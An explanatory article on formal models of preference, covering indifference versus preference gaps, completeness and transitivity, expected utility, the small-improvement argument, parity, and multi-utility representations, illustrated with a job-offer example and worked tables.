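# Indifference, missing preferences and uncertain values in formal models of preference

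## Preference orderings and utility functions

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another or ranks the two as equal. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people choose. Philosophers use them to work out what a rational person ought to choose, and some hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies that person's preferences. Both groups usually represent these comparisons with numbers called utilities, giving the preferred option the higher number.

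Any two numbers can be compared, so a utility function gives an order for every pair of options, but people do not rank every pair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. This differs from judging the two losses equally bad, and a formal model of her values has to distinguish the two states. A further puzzle arises when a person suspects that she has a ranking but does not know what it is.

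### The basic relations

A woman has three job offers. Offer A pays well but leaves her little free time, while offer B pays badly but leaves her a lot. Offer A-plus is offer A with a slightly higher salary.

Logicians and economists usually start from a single relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y (in symbols, X ≽ Y) when she ranks X at least as high as Y. For example, someone who weakly prefers tea to coffee may like tea more or like the two equally. The other relations are defined by whether X ≽ Y holds and whether Y ≽ X holds.

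| Is X at least as high as Y? | Is Y at least as high as X? | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) | She ranks A-plus above A, since the only difference is more money |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) | The same comparison with the offers swapped |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (X ~ Y) | Two copies of the same contract, one on white paper and one on cream |
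| No | No | Preference gap | She has thought about A and B and ranks neither at least as high as the other |

Writers also call a pair in the last row "incomparable". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry used "incommensurable" only for gaps that nothing could close.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she ranks at least one as high as the other. The job-seeker's preferences over the offers are complete if she ranks A-plus first, A second and B third, but not if she has no ranking of A and B. An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z. For example, someone with transitive preferences who ranks A-plus above A and A above B also ranks A-plus above B.

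In the textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a preference relation as a set of answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options, the agent says that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or regards them as equally desirable. Osborne and Rubinstein assume that she answers every question, and she cannot answer that she has no ranking, so completeness is built into the questionnaire before any mathematics is introduced.

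Most economists and many philosophers treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, though people often violate it. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of the roughly 1,300 responses received by April 2018, only 15 per cent contained no violation. The usual argument for the requirement is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She then has her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument depends on her paying something for every swap she prefers, whatever she has already paid, and critics question that assumption.

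A separate difficulty is that indifference may not be transitive. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between the two cups in every neighbouring pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some alternatives. In his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he suggests treating completeness as a condition for applying the theory, because a person who cannot compare her options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. Often a person doesn't need a full ranking to choose. If she prefers one of five options to the other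 four, the order of those four makes no difference to her choice.

Theorists who study gaps therefore tend to give up completeness and keep transitivity. A ranking can be transitive without being complete. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, a parent ranks one outing at least as high as another only when all her children do. Her ranking is transitive, but it has a gap between two outings whenever one child strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second.

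### Utility functions without risk

A utility function u gives each option a number. It represents an agent's preferences when, for every pair of options, she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). Suppose she ranks a above b, b equal to c, and c above d. Osborne and Rubinstein represent this ordering with the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17. The numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1 represent it equally well, as do any others with the same order and the same tie.

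Hausman explains why by imagining an agent who lists her options on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and equally ranked options on the same row. She may number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. When she knows exactly what each option will bring, she chooses an option from the highest row available to her, so the size of the gaps between the numbers doesn't affect her choice. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

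The word "utility" once meant a quantity of pleasure. In 1909, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of order. In the modern sense, an option has more utility because the agent ranks it higher, not the other way around.

For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by building one. They assign the number 1 to the lowest-ranked option and any that tie with it, then 2 to the lowest-ranked of the remaining options, and so on until every option has a number.

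On an infinite set the construction can fail. Suppose that pay and free time both vary continuously, and that a job-seeker ranks offers by pay alone, using free time only to break ties. Every level of pay would then need its own interval of utilities, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that belonged to no other, and there are more levels of pay than there are fractions. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that such failures can occur on finite sets too; the finite proof shows that this is a slip.)

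A utility function cannot represent preferences with gaps, even when there are few options. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so any preferences a utility function represents in this sense must be complete.

### Lotteries and expected utility

The size of the differences between utilities matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent ranks z above y and y above x, and must choose between y for certain and a coin toss that yields either x or z. If the utilities of x, y and z are 0, 1 and 4, the coin toss has an average utility of 2, which is higher than y's utility of 1. If the utilities are 0, 3 and 4, the average is still 2, but y's utility is now higher. The ordering of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine which option she should choose.

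Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to recover the size of the steps from preferences themselves. Their method treats every risky option as a lottery, meaning a list of prizes with a probability for each, and places conditions on how the agent ranks lotteries. Completeness and transitivity carry over from the case without risk. The standard list adds three more:

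- Continuity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, there is some mixture of x and z, at some probability, that she ranks exactly level with y.
- Independence: if two lotteries differ in only one prize, she ranks the lotteries as she ranks those two prizes.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities count, so winning a prize by getting two coin tosses right is the same to her as a one-in-four chance of it.

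An agent who meets all these conditions ranks lotteries as if by a function U that assigns each lottery the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call this average the lottery's expected utility. A lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise has expected utility pU(x) + (1 − p)U(y).

The numbers are much less arbitrary than before. We can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, but any other change would misrepresent some of the agent's preferences among lotteries. Hausman compares them to temperatures, where only the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. We can therefore meaningfully say that the step from x to y is larger than the step from y to z, but not that x is twice as good as y.

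The theorem also suggests a way to measure utility. Suppose that someone prefers bread to pineapple and pineapple to an apple. We set the apple's utility at 0 and the bread's at 1, then offer her a lottery that gives bread with probability p and the apple otherwise. We adjust p until she is indifferent between the lottery and the pineapple. If that happens at p = 0.7, the pineapple's utility is 0.7. The method relies on completeness. If her preferences are incomplete, there may be a range of probabilities at which she ranks neither the pineapple nor the lottery at least as high as the other, so the method doesn't give the pineapple a single utility.

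Most of the controversy over the added conditions concerns independence, but continuity also has odd consequences. If someone prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, continuity requires them to accept some lottery between the $100 and the torture in place of a sure $10, if the chance of torture is small enough. Hausman asks whether a person who refused every such lottery would be irrational. He also thinks that completeness is harder to defend under uncertainty than under certainty.

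### What "preference" can mean

Whether anyone has preference gaps depends partly on what a preference is. Suppose the job-seeker has no settled view about A and B, but a deadline arrives and she signs the contract for A.

On one account, someone who chooses A when she could have had B shows that she ranks A at least as high as B. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A preference is then a disposition to choose, and as Hausman points out, gaps in preference become impossible, because people always do something, even if they refuse to choose. Hausman rejects the definition because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, Romeo takes poison when he could have run away with Juliet, but only because he thinks she is dead.

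Hausman himself holds that a preference is a judgement of which option is better, taking into account everything the agent considers relevant. Osborne and Rubinstein also treat preferences as mental attitudes that exist apart from any choice. For example, a person can have preferences about what they would have done 3,000 years ago. In this sense of preference, the job-seeker can sign for A and still have no ranking of the two offers.

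The third sense concerns what a person would want on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls these preferences "ideally considered", meaning those she would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and no mistakes in reasoning. A gap in her present judgement might close under those conditions, or it might remain. It can be hard to know which, because there is no easy way to find out anyone's ideally considered preferences.

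### The job offers in numbers

Suppose each offer has a score out of ten for pay and another for free time, written in that order. Offer A is (8, 2), offer B is (2, 8) and A-plus is (9, 2). Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight the job-seeker puts on pay, and let the utility of an offer be w × pay + (1 − w) × free time. A then has higher utility than B if w is above 0.5, and lower utility if w is below 0.5.

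| Weight on pay | A (8, 2) | B (2, 8) | A-plus (9, 2) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | B, A-plus, A |
| w = 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | A-plus, A, B |

A-plus scores higher than A whenever the weight on pay is above zero, because it is better on pay and no worse on free time. The order of A and B reverses at w = 0.5, where both score 5.

Adding up weighted scores assumes that an extra point of free time is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. This is a strong assumption, and actual people may not value things that way. But the formula is simple enough to show where the difficulties lie.

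It is difficult to record that the job-seeker has no ranking of A and B, because every value of w ranks them. Even w = 0.5 ranks them as equal. A-plus helps distinguish equality from a missing ranking, since theorists test whether two options are equal by slightly improving one of them. One way to record a missing ranking is to keep several utility functions at once, such as one for each weight in the table.

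The other difficulty is whether not knowing w makes her values imprecise. There may be a fact about how much she cares about pay, so that w is either 0.4 or 0.6 and she doesn't know which. Her values would then be exact but her knowledge of them incomplete, which is called value uncertainty. If instead there is no such fact, and her values would leave A and B unranked even if she knew everything about herself and the jobs, then her values are indeterminate.

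The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides incomplete preferences along similar lines, by how many ways they could be completed. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, because the person already has a complete ranking and could discover it by introspection or further thought. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing yet determines which one she would reach. Others have none, typically because the options have advantages that she cannot compare.

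## Why equal utility cannot stand for a missing preference

When the job-seeker says she has no preference, she may mean any of four things. She may rank two offers as equal. She may not care about some feature of the offers, such as the colour of the paper. She may have considered two offers at length without reaching a ranking. Or she may never have considered one of the offers.

| What "no preference" means | Example | What a utility function would need |
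|---|---|---|
| She ranks two outcomes as equals | One offer's extra pay exactly makes up for its lost free time | The same number for both outcomes |
| She does not care about a feature | The colour of the contract | A number that stays the same whenever only the colour changes |
| She has considered two outcomes and has no ranking | Offers A and B | No pair of numbers will do |
| She has never considered an outcome | A job in a trade she has never heard of | There is no number to give it |

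She can rank two offers as equals and still care how they differ. If she puts equal weight on pay and free time, A (8, 2) and B (2, 8) both have a utility of 5, but she cares about both features, since an extra point of either would raise the utility by half a point. Not caring about colour is a much stronger condition. It requires u(pay, free time, white) = u(pay, free time, cream) at every level of pay and free time, and likewise for every other pair of colours. The condition would fail even if she preferred cream paper only for the best-paid job.

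If she has never considered an outcome, her utility function is undefined for it, and any lottery that includes it has no expected utility. Suppose a recruiter offers her a coin toss between A and an unfamiliar job C. With a weight of 0.6 on pay, A's utility is 5.6, so the toss's expected utility would be 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × u(C). Because u(C) is undefined, the sum is too, and this would be true even if C's chance were one in a million. Setting u(C) to 0 would not solve the problem, because 0 on her scale is the utility of a job with no pay and no free time. C would then rank level with the worst job possible.

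She could sometimes avoid the problem by treating C as a lottery over jobs she has considered. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) handles ignorance this way in *Foundations of Statistics*. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage adds that question to the description of the world, which turns two possible states into four. But this covers only possibilities the cook has thought of, because Savage builds each decision problem from the consequences the person envisages. He admits that he has no general rule for choosing how much to include.

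The difference between ranking A and B as equals and having no ranking of them is the hardest to see from outside, since in both cases a person may pick either one. In *Modeling parity and incomparability*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2007) describes it as a difference in how she comes to choose. An indifferent person is equally ready to take either option, so she takes one without trouble. A person with a preference gap sees reasons for each option but cannot weigh them against each other, so she chooses because she has to, with the conflict unresolved.

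The philosopher John Broome objected that whatever a person does, she must in some sense have had a disposition to do it. Rabinowicz answers that he means a disposition to make a deliberate and reasoned choice, and that not everything a person does comes from one. He also assumes that the person is familiar with both options. He thinks that if she is not, reason may require her to have no preference.

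### The small-improvement argument

How a choice feels is weak evidence that two options are unranked. The usual argument for preference gaps instead compares them with a third option. This idea comes from Savage, whose book first appeared in 1954. He reasoned that if a person regards two acts as equivalent, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of them should make her choose it.

Savage wanted a way to detect indifference, but later writers used the same test to argue that some people who prefer neither option are not indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In a well-known case from Joseph Raz, a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly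 better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang, the philosopher who named the argument, compares law with philosophy and raises the lawyer's salary by $1,000.

For the job offers, the argument runs as follows:

1. She does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A-plus to A, because the only difference is a higher salary.
3. She does not prefer A-plus to B.
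4. If she ranked A and B as equals, then by transitivity she would prefer A-plus to B.
5. So she does not rank A and B as equals.
6. So she has a preference gap between A and B.

The first three steps are her preferences. Step 4 follows from the transitivity of weak preference. Suppose A ~ B. Then A-plus ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A-plus ≽ B. Now suppose B ≽ A-plus. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ A-plus, so A ≽ A-plus, which contradicts step 2. She therefore ranks A-plus at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A-plus, which means she strictly prefers A-plus to B.

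The same premises imply a gap between A-plus and B. By step 3, she does not prefer A-plus to B. If she ranked B at least as high as A-plus, she would have to rank B above A, which contradicts step 1.

Indifference is transitive whenever weak preference is. If X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z give X ≽ Z, while Z ≽ Y and Y ≽ X give Z ≽ X, so X ~ Z. Being unranked is not transitive, since she ranks neither A-plus against B nor B against A, but prefers A-plus to A. Unlike options she ranks as equals, unranked options therefore can't always replace each other in comparisons.

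The improvement has to be small because a large one would show little. If A's salary rose tenfold, someone might prefer A to B whether the two had started out as equals or unranked. The test is also more informative when the improvement produces no preference, because that shows A and B were not equals. If it does produce one, they may have been equals, or they may have been unranked with A already close to being preferred. A further difficulty, which Savage noticed, is that the tester must already know what this person would count as a small bonus.

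Some versions of the argument do not mention transitivity. In a 2016 version, Messerli and Reuter write "x = y" for two equally good options and then substitute one for the other, which they say ordinary logic allows. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that logic allows this only when x and y are the same thing. Two jobs can be equally good without being the same job. To substitute B for A in a comparison with A-plus, we have to assume that equally good options compare the same way with every other option, and that assumption already implies step 4.

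### One number for each option

A utility function gives every option a real number, so it must either rank A and B as equal or put one above the other. The job-seeker prefers neither offer, but giving both the same number misrepresents her preferences. Suppose A and B both get 5. She prefers A-plus to A, so A-plus must get a higher number, such as 5.5. The function then also ranks A-plus above B, although she does not prefer A-plus to B. This happens whatever numbers are used, because if u(A) equals u(B), any number greater than u(A) is also greater than u(B).

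MacIver, in *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2*, finds the same error in a case where the decision-maker lacks information. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) A school with 50 students can spend money on teachers or on lunches for children who would otherwise go hungry. The person running it cares about one thing only, the number of students who get at least one B grade. One teacher and 20 fed students is clearly better than two teachers and no fed students. One teacher and no fed students is clearly worse. (MacIver's text has nine teachers in this last case, evidently a slip for one.)

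Suppose the one-teacher school now loses its 20 lunches one at a time. At some point it becomes worse than the two-teacher school, but over a wide middle range the person in charge can't tell which is better. Suppose nine and ten lunches both fall in that range. If he records both comparisons with the two-teacher school as indifference, transitivity implies that he is indifferent between nine lunches and ten. But he prefers ten, because with the same teacher it is better to feed ten students than nine.

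A commenter, Paul Crowley, objected that the person in charge could assign a probability to each possible set of grades for a given number of teachers and lunches, then rank the combinations of teachers and lunches by their expected number of successful students. MacIver replied that working out those probabilities may take more time and evidence than the person has. He argued that running out of time before reaching a decision is not the same as finding that one is indifferent.

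Unlike in the job-offer case, the school's utility function is complete, and more information would settle the comparison. The pattern of comparisons is still the same. The small-improvement test can show that two options were not ranked as equals, but it cannot by itself distinguish a missing ranking from an unknown or vague one.

### Savage's case for completeness

Savage made completeness part of his first postulate. His basic relation was "is not preferred to", where preferring f to g means, roughly, that a person would choose f if she had to choose between the two. She cannot prefer f to g and also g to f, so at least one is "not preferred to" the other. This gives completeness with very little argument, but it also means that someone with no ranking of f and g counts as indifferent between them, since she prefers neither.

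The more demanding assumption is that "is not preferred to" is transitive. The job-seeker does not prefer A-plus to B, and she does not prefer B to A. If the relation were transitive, she would not prefer A-plus to A, but she does.

Reading "not worse" as "at least as good" causes trouble in ethics too. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. In *Parity and Pareto*, the philosopher Brian Hedden notes that many famous writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse", and argues that the altered principle can produce a circular ranking of outcomes. For example, suppose that for each of three people, job A-plus is better than job A, while job B is neither better nor worse than A or A-plus.

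| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | A | A-plus | B |
| Outcome 2 | A-plus | B | A |
| Outcome 3 | B | A | A-plus |

Moving from outcome 1 to outcome 2 gives Ann a better job and gives neither Ben nor Cal a worse one. Moving from outcome 2 to outcome 3 does the same for Cal, and moving from outcome 3 back to outcome 1 does the same for Ben. The altered principle therefore ranks outcome 2 above outcome 1, outcome 3 above outcome 2, and outcome 1 above outcome 3, which is a cycle. The original principle does not produce this cycle, because B is not at least as good as A-plus.

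Savage considered dropping completeness. He granted that a partial ordering, in which some acts are incomparable, would seem to express "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation" that we may not want to call indifference. But he guessed that it would prove "a blind alley", losing much of the theory's power for little or no gain in realism. He added that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the question. A partial ordering would also have fitted badly with his view that a person's decisions, not her answers to introspective questions, should determine what she prefers.

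Savage's small bonus can be used to distinguish indifference from a missing preference. The bonus settles the choice for someone who ranks A and B as equals, but someone who has no ranking of the two may remain as undecided as before. This counts against some readers' defense of the postulate, which Savage himself does not give, that a partial ordering would create two kinds of indifference that nobody could tell apart.

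A theory can include both indifference and missing preferences without being defective. John Conway's ordering of two-player games has both. In these games, a player who cannot move loses. One such game has no moves at all, and in another, whoever goes first makes a single move that ends the game. A player would rather have the one-move game if she goes first and the empty game if she goes second, so Conway's ordering ranks neither above the other. It doesn't make them equal either, because equal games can replace each other without affecting who wins, and swapping these two changes the winner.

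### Keeping completeness and giving up transitivity

The small-improvement argument assumes that preferences are transitive and concludes that they can be incomplete. Raleigh shows that we can equally well assume completeness and conclude that preferences can be intransitive. If the job-seeker's preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between A and B, since she prefers neither. She prefers A-plus to A, so transitivity would require her to prefer A-plus to B, but she does not. Her three reported preferences are compatible with completeness or with transitivity, but not with both, and the argument gives no reason to keep one over the other. Anyone who wants to keep both has to reject the reports. Donald Regan, for instance, holds that a fully rational person would judge only that she is uncertain how A and B compare.

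In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) gave an independent reason to doubt that indifference is transitive. He objected that standard theory, by sorting options into classes of exact equals, requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they cannot do. In a threshold model of the kind he introduced, every option still has a numerical utility, but a person prefers X to Y only if X's utility is higher by more than some threshold. If the difference is smaller, she is indifferent. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the utilities of A, B and A-plus are 0, 0.6 and 1.2. She is then indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-plus, but she prefers A-plus to A.

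| Comparison | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | Indifference |
| B and A-plus | 0.6 | Indifference |
| A and A-plus | 1.2 | Strict preference for A-plus |

This is the job-seeker's whole pattern, with no gaps in it. A single real-valued function can therefore reproduce her reports, as long as we don't take indifference to mean that the function's values are equal.

Threshold models suit perception well. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* reports that psychologists have studied the smallest noticeable difference in a stimulus since the nineteenth century, and that under Weber's law of 1834 this difference is proportional to the starting level. Someone who notices only changes of 10 per cent or more cannot tell 100 grains of sugar from 109, or 109 from 118, but can tell 100 from 118. If each amount is represented by its logarithm, equal ratios become equal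 differences, so one fixed threshold works at every level of sweetness.

Threshold models suit the job-seeker less well. She can see the difference between A and B at least as easily as the difference between A and A-plus. Yet for the model to fit, the difference between A and B must fall below her threshold, while the small pay rise that separates A-plus from A must exceed it. The threshold would therefore have to limit how finely she can judge overall value rather than what she can perceive.

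Given her preferences, a threshold model must assign B a higher utility than A, as the table does. She prefers A-plus to A, so u(A-plus) > u(A) + 1. She does not prefer A-plus to B, so u(A-plus) ≤ u(B) + 1. Together these give u(B) > u(A). Now let B-plus be offer B with slightly more free time, and suppose that she prefers B-plus to B but does not prefer it to A. The same reasoning gives u(A) > u(B), which is a contradiction. A threshold model therefore cannot represent someone who prefers each improved offer to its original but not to the other offer.

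Giving each option its own threshold does not remove the contradiction. The threshold would have to depend on the pair, being narrow when two jobs differ only in pay and wide when one offers pay and the other free time. Such a wide threshold is hard to distinguish from a preference gap. A defender of completeness could also drop thresholds and call every case without a strict preference "indifference". This is consistent, as Raleigh's reversal shows, but the word then covers both the person who ranks A and B as equals and the person who is torn between them. Intransitive indifference seems a good account of the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar, but a gap is more informative for a job-seeker who is undecided in both directions.

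### Options on a par

If A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good, the two are incomparable only if those are the only three ways in which things can compare. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth, being "on a par". Her claim is about how good things are in some respect, such as creativity or goodness as a career, though she thinks that preferences need a fourth category as well. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, connects the usual list of three with the habit of modelling comparisons on real numbers, which can only be greater, smaller or equal.

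Derek Parfit had earlier described a literary prize with two poets and a novelist as candidates. The First Poet is no better and no worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Even so, the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal".

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative than the other, and she thinks their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that we can still compare them, she imagines a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, which makes the two comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, we can work back along the row and conclude that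 Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable with" is vague in the way that "heap" is, and that Chang's reasons for denying this fail. Making the term precise would not by itself save the argument, because a sharp boundary could then fall between two neighbouring sculptors, and we would need some further reason to think that a small difference never crosses it. Chang restricts her principle to comparisons that balance one respect against another, since a fixed rule could produce a sharp break.

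Rabinowicz offers a way to understand parity without relying on the row of sculptors. He builds on Joshua Gert's suggestion that judgements of value are judgements about which preferences are reasonable.

| Relation between X and Y | What reason permits |
|---|---|
| X is better than Y | Only preferring X |
| X and Y are equally good | Only indifference |
| X and Y are on a par | Preferring X, and also preferring Y |
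| X and Y are incomparable | Only having no preference and no indifference |

Two people can therefore disagree about Mozart and Michelangelo without either of them making a mistake. A person can have one of four attitudes to a pair: preferring X, preferring Y, being indifferent or having a gap. Each attitude may or may not be rationally permissible, but at least one must be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. Four of these count as parity because they include both preferring X and preferring Y as permissible attitudes.

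The analysis also explains why a small improvement to A does not make it better than B. Suppose weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on pay are both reasonable. A-plus ranks above A at both weights, so it is better than A. But B ranks first at 0.4 and last at 0.6, so it is on a par with both A and A-plus.

Gert had modelled parity differently, by giving each option a range of reasonable strengths of preference. In his model, X is better than Y only if the bottom of X's range is above the top of Y's. One of his own examples compares a week of itching from poison ivy with a day of it. The day is plainly better, but if reasonable people may differ widely over how bad each would be, the two ranges overlap and the model permits someone to prefer the week. Rabinowicz adds that two different things could be equally good only if both ranges were the same single number, and that the model cannot satisfactorily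 represent incomparable options. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves mathematically that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

On Rabinowicz's analysis, someone who judges two jobs to be on a par need not have a preference gap. She may prefer job A and accept that another person could just as reasonably prefer job B. Her utility function would record her preference but not her view that the opposite preference was also reasonable. Two things are incomparable, by contrast, when a preference gap is rationally required. Rabinowicz is unsure whether two things of the same kind are ever incomparable. He thinks the most promising cases are tragic dilemmas such as *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save, and where preferring one child and being indifferent may both be wrong.

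## Representing gaps with sets of utility functions

A single utility function ranks every pair of options, so it gives the job-seeker preferences she doesn't have. Some theorists keep the single function but don't treat every difference between its values as a preference. Others use several functions and count only the comparisons on which they all agree.

### Aumann's one-way utility

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires complete preferences. In his example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if those chances are swapped. She may still be unwilling to name the exact chance at which her preference changes. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume completeness.

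The theory keeps one function U, which gives each lottery its expected utility. For any lotteries p and q, the function has to meet two conditions:

- If she strictly prefers p to q, then U(p) > U(q).
- If she is indifferent between p and q, then U(p) = U(q).

In the standard theory both conditions also hold in reverse, so a higher number always means a preference, whereas here it may instead mean a gap.

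Suppose the job-seeker's values determine only that pay deserves a weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and she prefers one offer to another only when it scores higher at every weight in that range. She then prefers A-plus to A but does not rank A against B. The utility functions that give pay a weight of 0.45 and 0.55 both meet Aumann's conditions.

| Weight on pay | A (8, 2) | B (2, 8) | A-plus (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
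| 0.45 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.15 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.85 |

Both functions rank A-plus above A, as she does. They rank A and B in opposite orders, but she prefers neither to the other. Someone who saw only the first row could not tell whether she prefers B to A or has a gap between them. A weight of 0.5 also meets the conditions and gives A and B 5 each, which looks like indifference. A function of this kind never contradicts her preferences, but nobody can work them out from it.

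Aumann (1964) corrected two theorems in the original paper. Theorem B was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of the "archimedean" assumption. This assumption is a form of continuity that roughly rules out prizes so good that even the tiniest chance of one outweighs everything else. Theorem C needed a matching change. The correction did not change the one-way idea of utility.

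### Unanimity among utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hinted at another approach in 1944. They thought a theory without completeness was possible and would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it. Aumann could not see how to work out the details. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked them out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), using a set of utility functions.

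Call the set 𝒰, and write E_p(u) for the expected utility of lottery p according to function u. The rule is:

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in 𝒰.

This is a multi-utility representation. It uses the same rule as the parent in the earlier example, who ranks one outing at least as high as another only when all her children do. The other relations follow from that rule.

| What the functions in the set give | Relation |
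|---|---|
| All give p at least as much as q, and at least one gives p more | Strict preference for p |
| All give p and q the same | Indifference |
| At least one gives p more, and at least one gives q more | Preference gap |

For the job-seeker, the set contains one function for each weight w from 0.4 to 0.6. Offer A has utility 8w + 2(1 − w), which simplifies to 2 + 6w. Offer B has utility 8 − 6w, and A-plus has utility 2 + 7w.

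| Comparison | Difference in utility | Range as w goes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus minus A | w | 0.4 to 0.6 | Strict preference for A-plus |
| A minus B | 12w − 6 | −1.2 to 1.2 | Gap |
| A-plus minus B | 13w − 6 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Gap |

A-plus beats A at every weight. B beats A-plus when w is below 6/13 (about 0.46) and loses to it when w is above that. The set therefore reproduces all her preferences in the small-improvement argument without making them intransitive.

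The range of weights also gives a range of exchange rates between pay and free time. She prefers to give up a point of free time for at least 1.5 points of pay, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1 at the lowest weight on pay. She prefers to keep the free time if she would get two-thirds of a point of pay or less. Between those rates she has no ranking. A large enough improvement therefore closes the gap. Raising A's pay to the maximum of ten is not enough, because at a weight of 0.4 (10, 2) scores 5.2 and B scores 5.6, but an offer of (10, 3) beats B at every weight.

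In this model, she is indifferent between two options when they have the same utility at every weight. Two copies of the same contract, one on white paper and one on cream, are a trivial case. For a less trivial one, let job D score (5, 5), so that its utility is 5 at every weight. A coin toss between A and B has expected utility ½(2 + 6w) + ½(8 − 6w) = 5 at every weight, so she is indifferent between the toss and D, although she has no ranking of A and B, or of A and D.

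A small improvement confirms this. If D's pay rises from 5 to 5.1, D scores higher than the coin toss at every weight, so she now prefers D. The same rise in A's pay leaves her still undecided between A and B. A single function with w = 0.5 would have scored D, A, B and the coin toss equally before either rise.

### The theorem and why it holds

The job-seeker's set of weights was an assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show when such a set must exist. They start from a weak preference relation over lotteries that is transitive and ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, and add two axioms:

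- Independence: if p ≽ q, then mixing both with the same third lottery r, in the same proportions, preserves the preference. In symbols, λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if one sequence of lotteries converges to p and another to q, and she weakly prefers every lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

Her preferences meet both axioms if and only if they have a multi-utility representation by a closed and convex set of continuous functions. A set is closed if it includes its own limits, and convex if it includes the average of any two of its members. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, which covers any finite list of prizes and all sums of money from zero to some maximum.

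This continuity axiom differs from the standard one, which requires a person to be indifferent between a prize and some mixture of a better and a worse prize. That requirement rules out many gaps. Suppose a lottery gives the job-seeker a perfect job (10, 10) with probability p and a worthless one (0, 0) otherwise. Its expected utility is 10p at every weight, while B's utility ranges from 4.4 to 5.6 depending on the weight. She prefers B when p is 0.44 or less and the lottery when p is 0.56 or more, but no value of p makes her indifferent, as the standard axiom would require.

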